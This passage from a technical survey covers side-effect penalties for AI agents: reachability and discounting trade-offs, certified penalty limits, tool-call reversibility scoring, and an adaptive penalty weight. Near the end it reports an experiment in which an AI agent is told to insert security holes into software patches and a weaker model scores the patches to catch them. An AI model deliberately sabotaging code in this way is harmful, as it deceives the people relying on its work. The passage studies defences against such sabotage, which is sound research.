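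Another approach adds two penalties together. One uses undiscounted reachability, so it penalizes only permanent losses, however distant. The other uses a low discount factor, such as 0.9, and penalizes delays to nearby options. In a deterministic world, one graph search per target gives the values for both. If outcomes are random, the undiscounted part requires interval iteration on a model without loops, and the amount of computation depends on the model. The discounted part adds 44 rounds to reach an interval width of 0.01.

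This combination penalizes the loss of the storeroom, harm 2,000 steps away and the delay to the fire extinguisher. Its discounted part still gives a penalty of about 0.70 for the box in the corner that someone frees with probability one in a million per step. The combination misses distant options that become much slower to reach without being lost, such as a storeroom that moves from 500 to 50,000 steps away.

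Averaging over several discount factors works less well. Using 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 takes 5,106 rounds, only 11% more than 0.999 alone, but the lowest discount factor brings back the penalty for small delays. Losing the storeroom then counts as much as about six one-step delays of adjacent options, compared with about 600 at 0.999 alone. It is better to keep the results for each discount factor separate and set a limit for each.

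The next table compares these measures in a deterministic world, with the two parts of the combination weighted equally. The round counts are what value iteration requires when the world involves chance.

| Measure | Rounds | Loss 500 steps away | Loss 2,000 steps away | One-step delay of an adjacent option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 0.9986 | 3,322 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.0014 |
| Deadline of 500 steps | 500 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
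| Arrival time capped at 1,000, divided by 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Average of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 | 5,106 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Permanent losses plus discounting at 0.9 | 44 plus the undiscounted part | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, try to separate accuracy from convergence in a different way. They estimate how close a humanoid robot will come to falling or colliding. With ordinary discounting, convergence requires $\gamma < 1$ but accuracy requires $\gamma$ close to 1. Their update looks ahead a random number of steps $n$, with a mean of $1/(1-\lambda)$, and relies on the existing estimate beyond that point only with probability $\delta^n$. Each update therefore multiplies the error by at most

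$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^n] = \frac{\delta(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\delta},$$

which is about 0.50 when both parameters are 0.99. One-step updates at $\gamma = 0.99$ take 69 rounds to halve the error. However, each of the new updates looks 100 steps ahead on average, so in an explicit model the method would mostly move the work from many short updates into fewer long ones. It makes more sense for learning from recorded runs, where the later steps are already available. There it gave more accurate safety estimates than one-step updates.

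### Certifying only a limit

Sometimes a designer only needs proof that an action's penalty is below some limit $c$. The program can then stop as soon as its upper bound falls below $c$. If the true penalty is $P$, this takes at most about

$$\frac{\ln\big(2/(c-P)\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

rounds. At $\gamma = 0.9986$, that is 2,161 rounds if the penalty is 0.1 below the limit and 3,822 if it is 0.01 below. If the designer blocks every action that the program hasn't cleared in time, a slow proof makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

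When the limit applies to reachability itself, any discount factor gives a valid proof. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* shows that the set of states found to allow a safe arrival under discounting always lies within the true set. Similarly, proving that discounted reachability is at least 0.9 proves that the undiscounted probability is too. This doesn't carry over to penalties, because they subtract one reachability from another, and a low discount factor can make the difference too small.

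A limit can also replace the weight $\beta$. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* explains that Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and reduce side effects within an allowed loss of task performance. The paper instead puts the constraint on harm first and lets the agent pursue its own objective within that constraint. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a one-step version of attainable utility preservation strictly above the task. Strict ranking is awkward for certified penalties because the agent should compare task rewards only among actions tied for the smallest penalty. If the upper and lower bounds on each penalty differ, they can't prove that two penalties are equal, but they can prove that both are below a limit.

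*POLAR* (2026) applies a limit to agents that use software tools. It scores how well later tool calls could reverse an action. An action that is reversible only under some condition gets credit if that condition holds in the current state and 0 otherwise. External side effects always score 0. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the system blocks calls that score below a threshold.

A strict limit can rule out useful tasks. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. Requiring the starting state to stay reachable would forbid this, whatever the reward. A limit on each action can also be too lenient, since 100 actions that each lose 0.01 may add up to a loss of 1. The designer can prevent this by limiting the total loss over the whole task.

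### Calibrating the weight from observed losses

Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary values of attainable utility preservation with arbitrary scores $q_i$, which may come from smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action $a$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $a_0$ is a safe baseline action. The agent picks the action with the highest utility minus $\lambda_t\Delta$. After each action it observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

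$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

The weight rises when the loss exceeds the target $\alpha$ and falls otherwise. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. The average loss up to time $t$ is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1},$$

even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, that the baseline action never causes a loss, and that every other action has a positive penalty.

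The method was tested on 300 software repair tasks. For each task, an AI agent made three attempts at a patch, and on the most thorough attempt it had a 50% chance of being told to insert a security hole. A weaker model scored each patch in ten calls. With a target of 5%, the system deployed a deliberately vulnerable patch in 5.0% of tasks and solved 14.3%. Without the penalty, the rates were 55.0% and 29.0%. Always choosing the patch from the least thorough attempt led to no deliberately vulnerable patches and solved 12.0% of tasks.

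The guarantee covers the long-run average of observed losses, not the size of the penalty for any single action. With a target of 5%, it allows about 500 full losses in 10,000 steps, and all of them could be irreversible. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

If losses can take up to $D$ steps to become visible, the bound grows by $D/(t+1)$. A delay of 500 steps adds 0.05 after 10,000 steps, which is as large as the target. The update changes only the weight, not the scores. If the scores are values computed with too low a discount factor, a distant loss barely affects $\Delta$, and the weight starts to rise only after the loss has happened.
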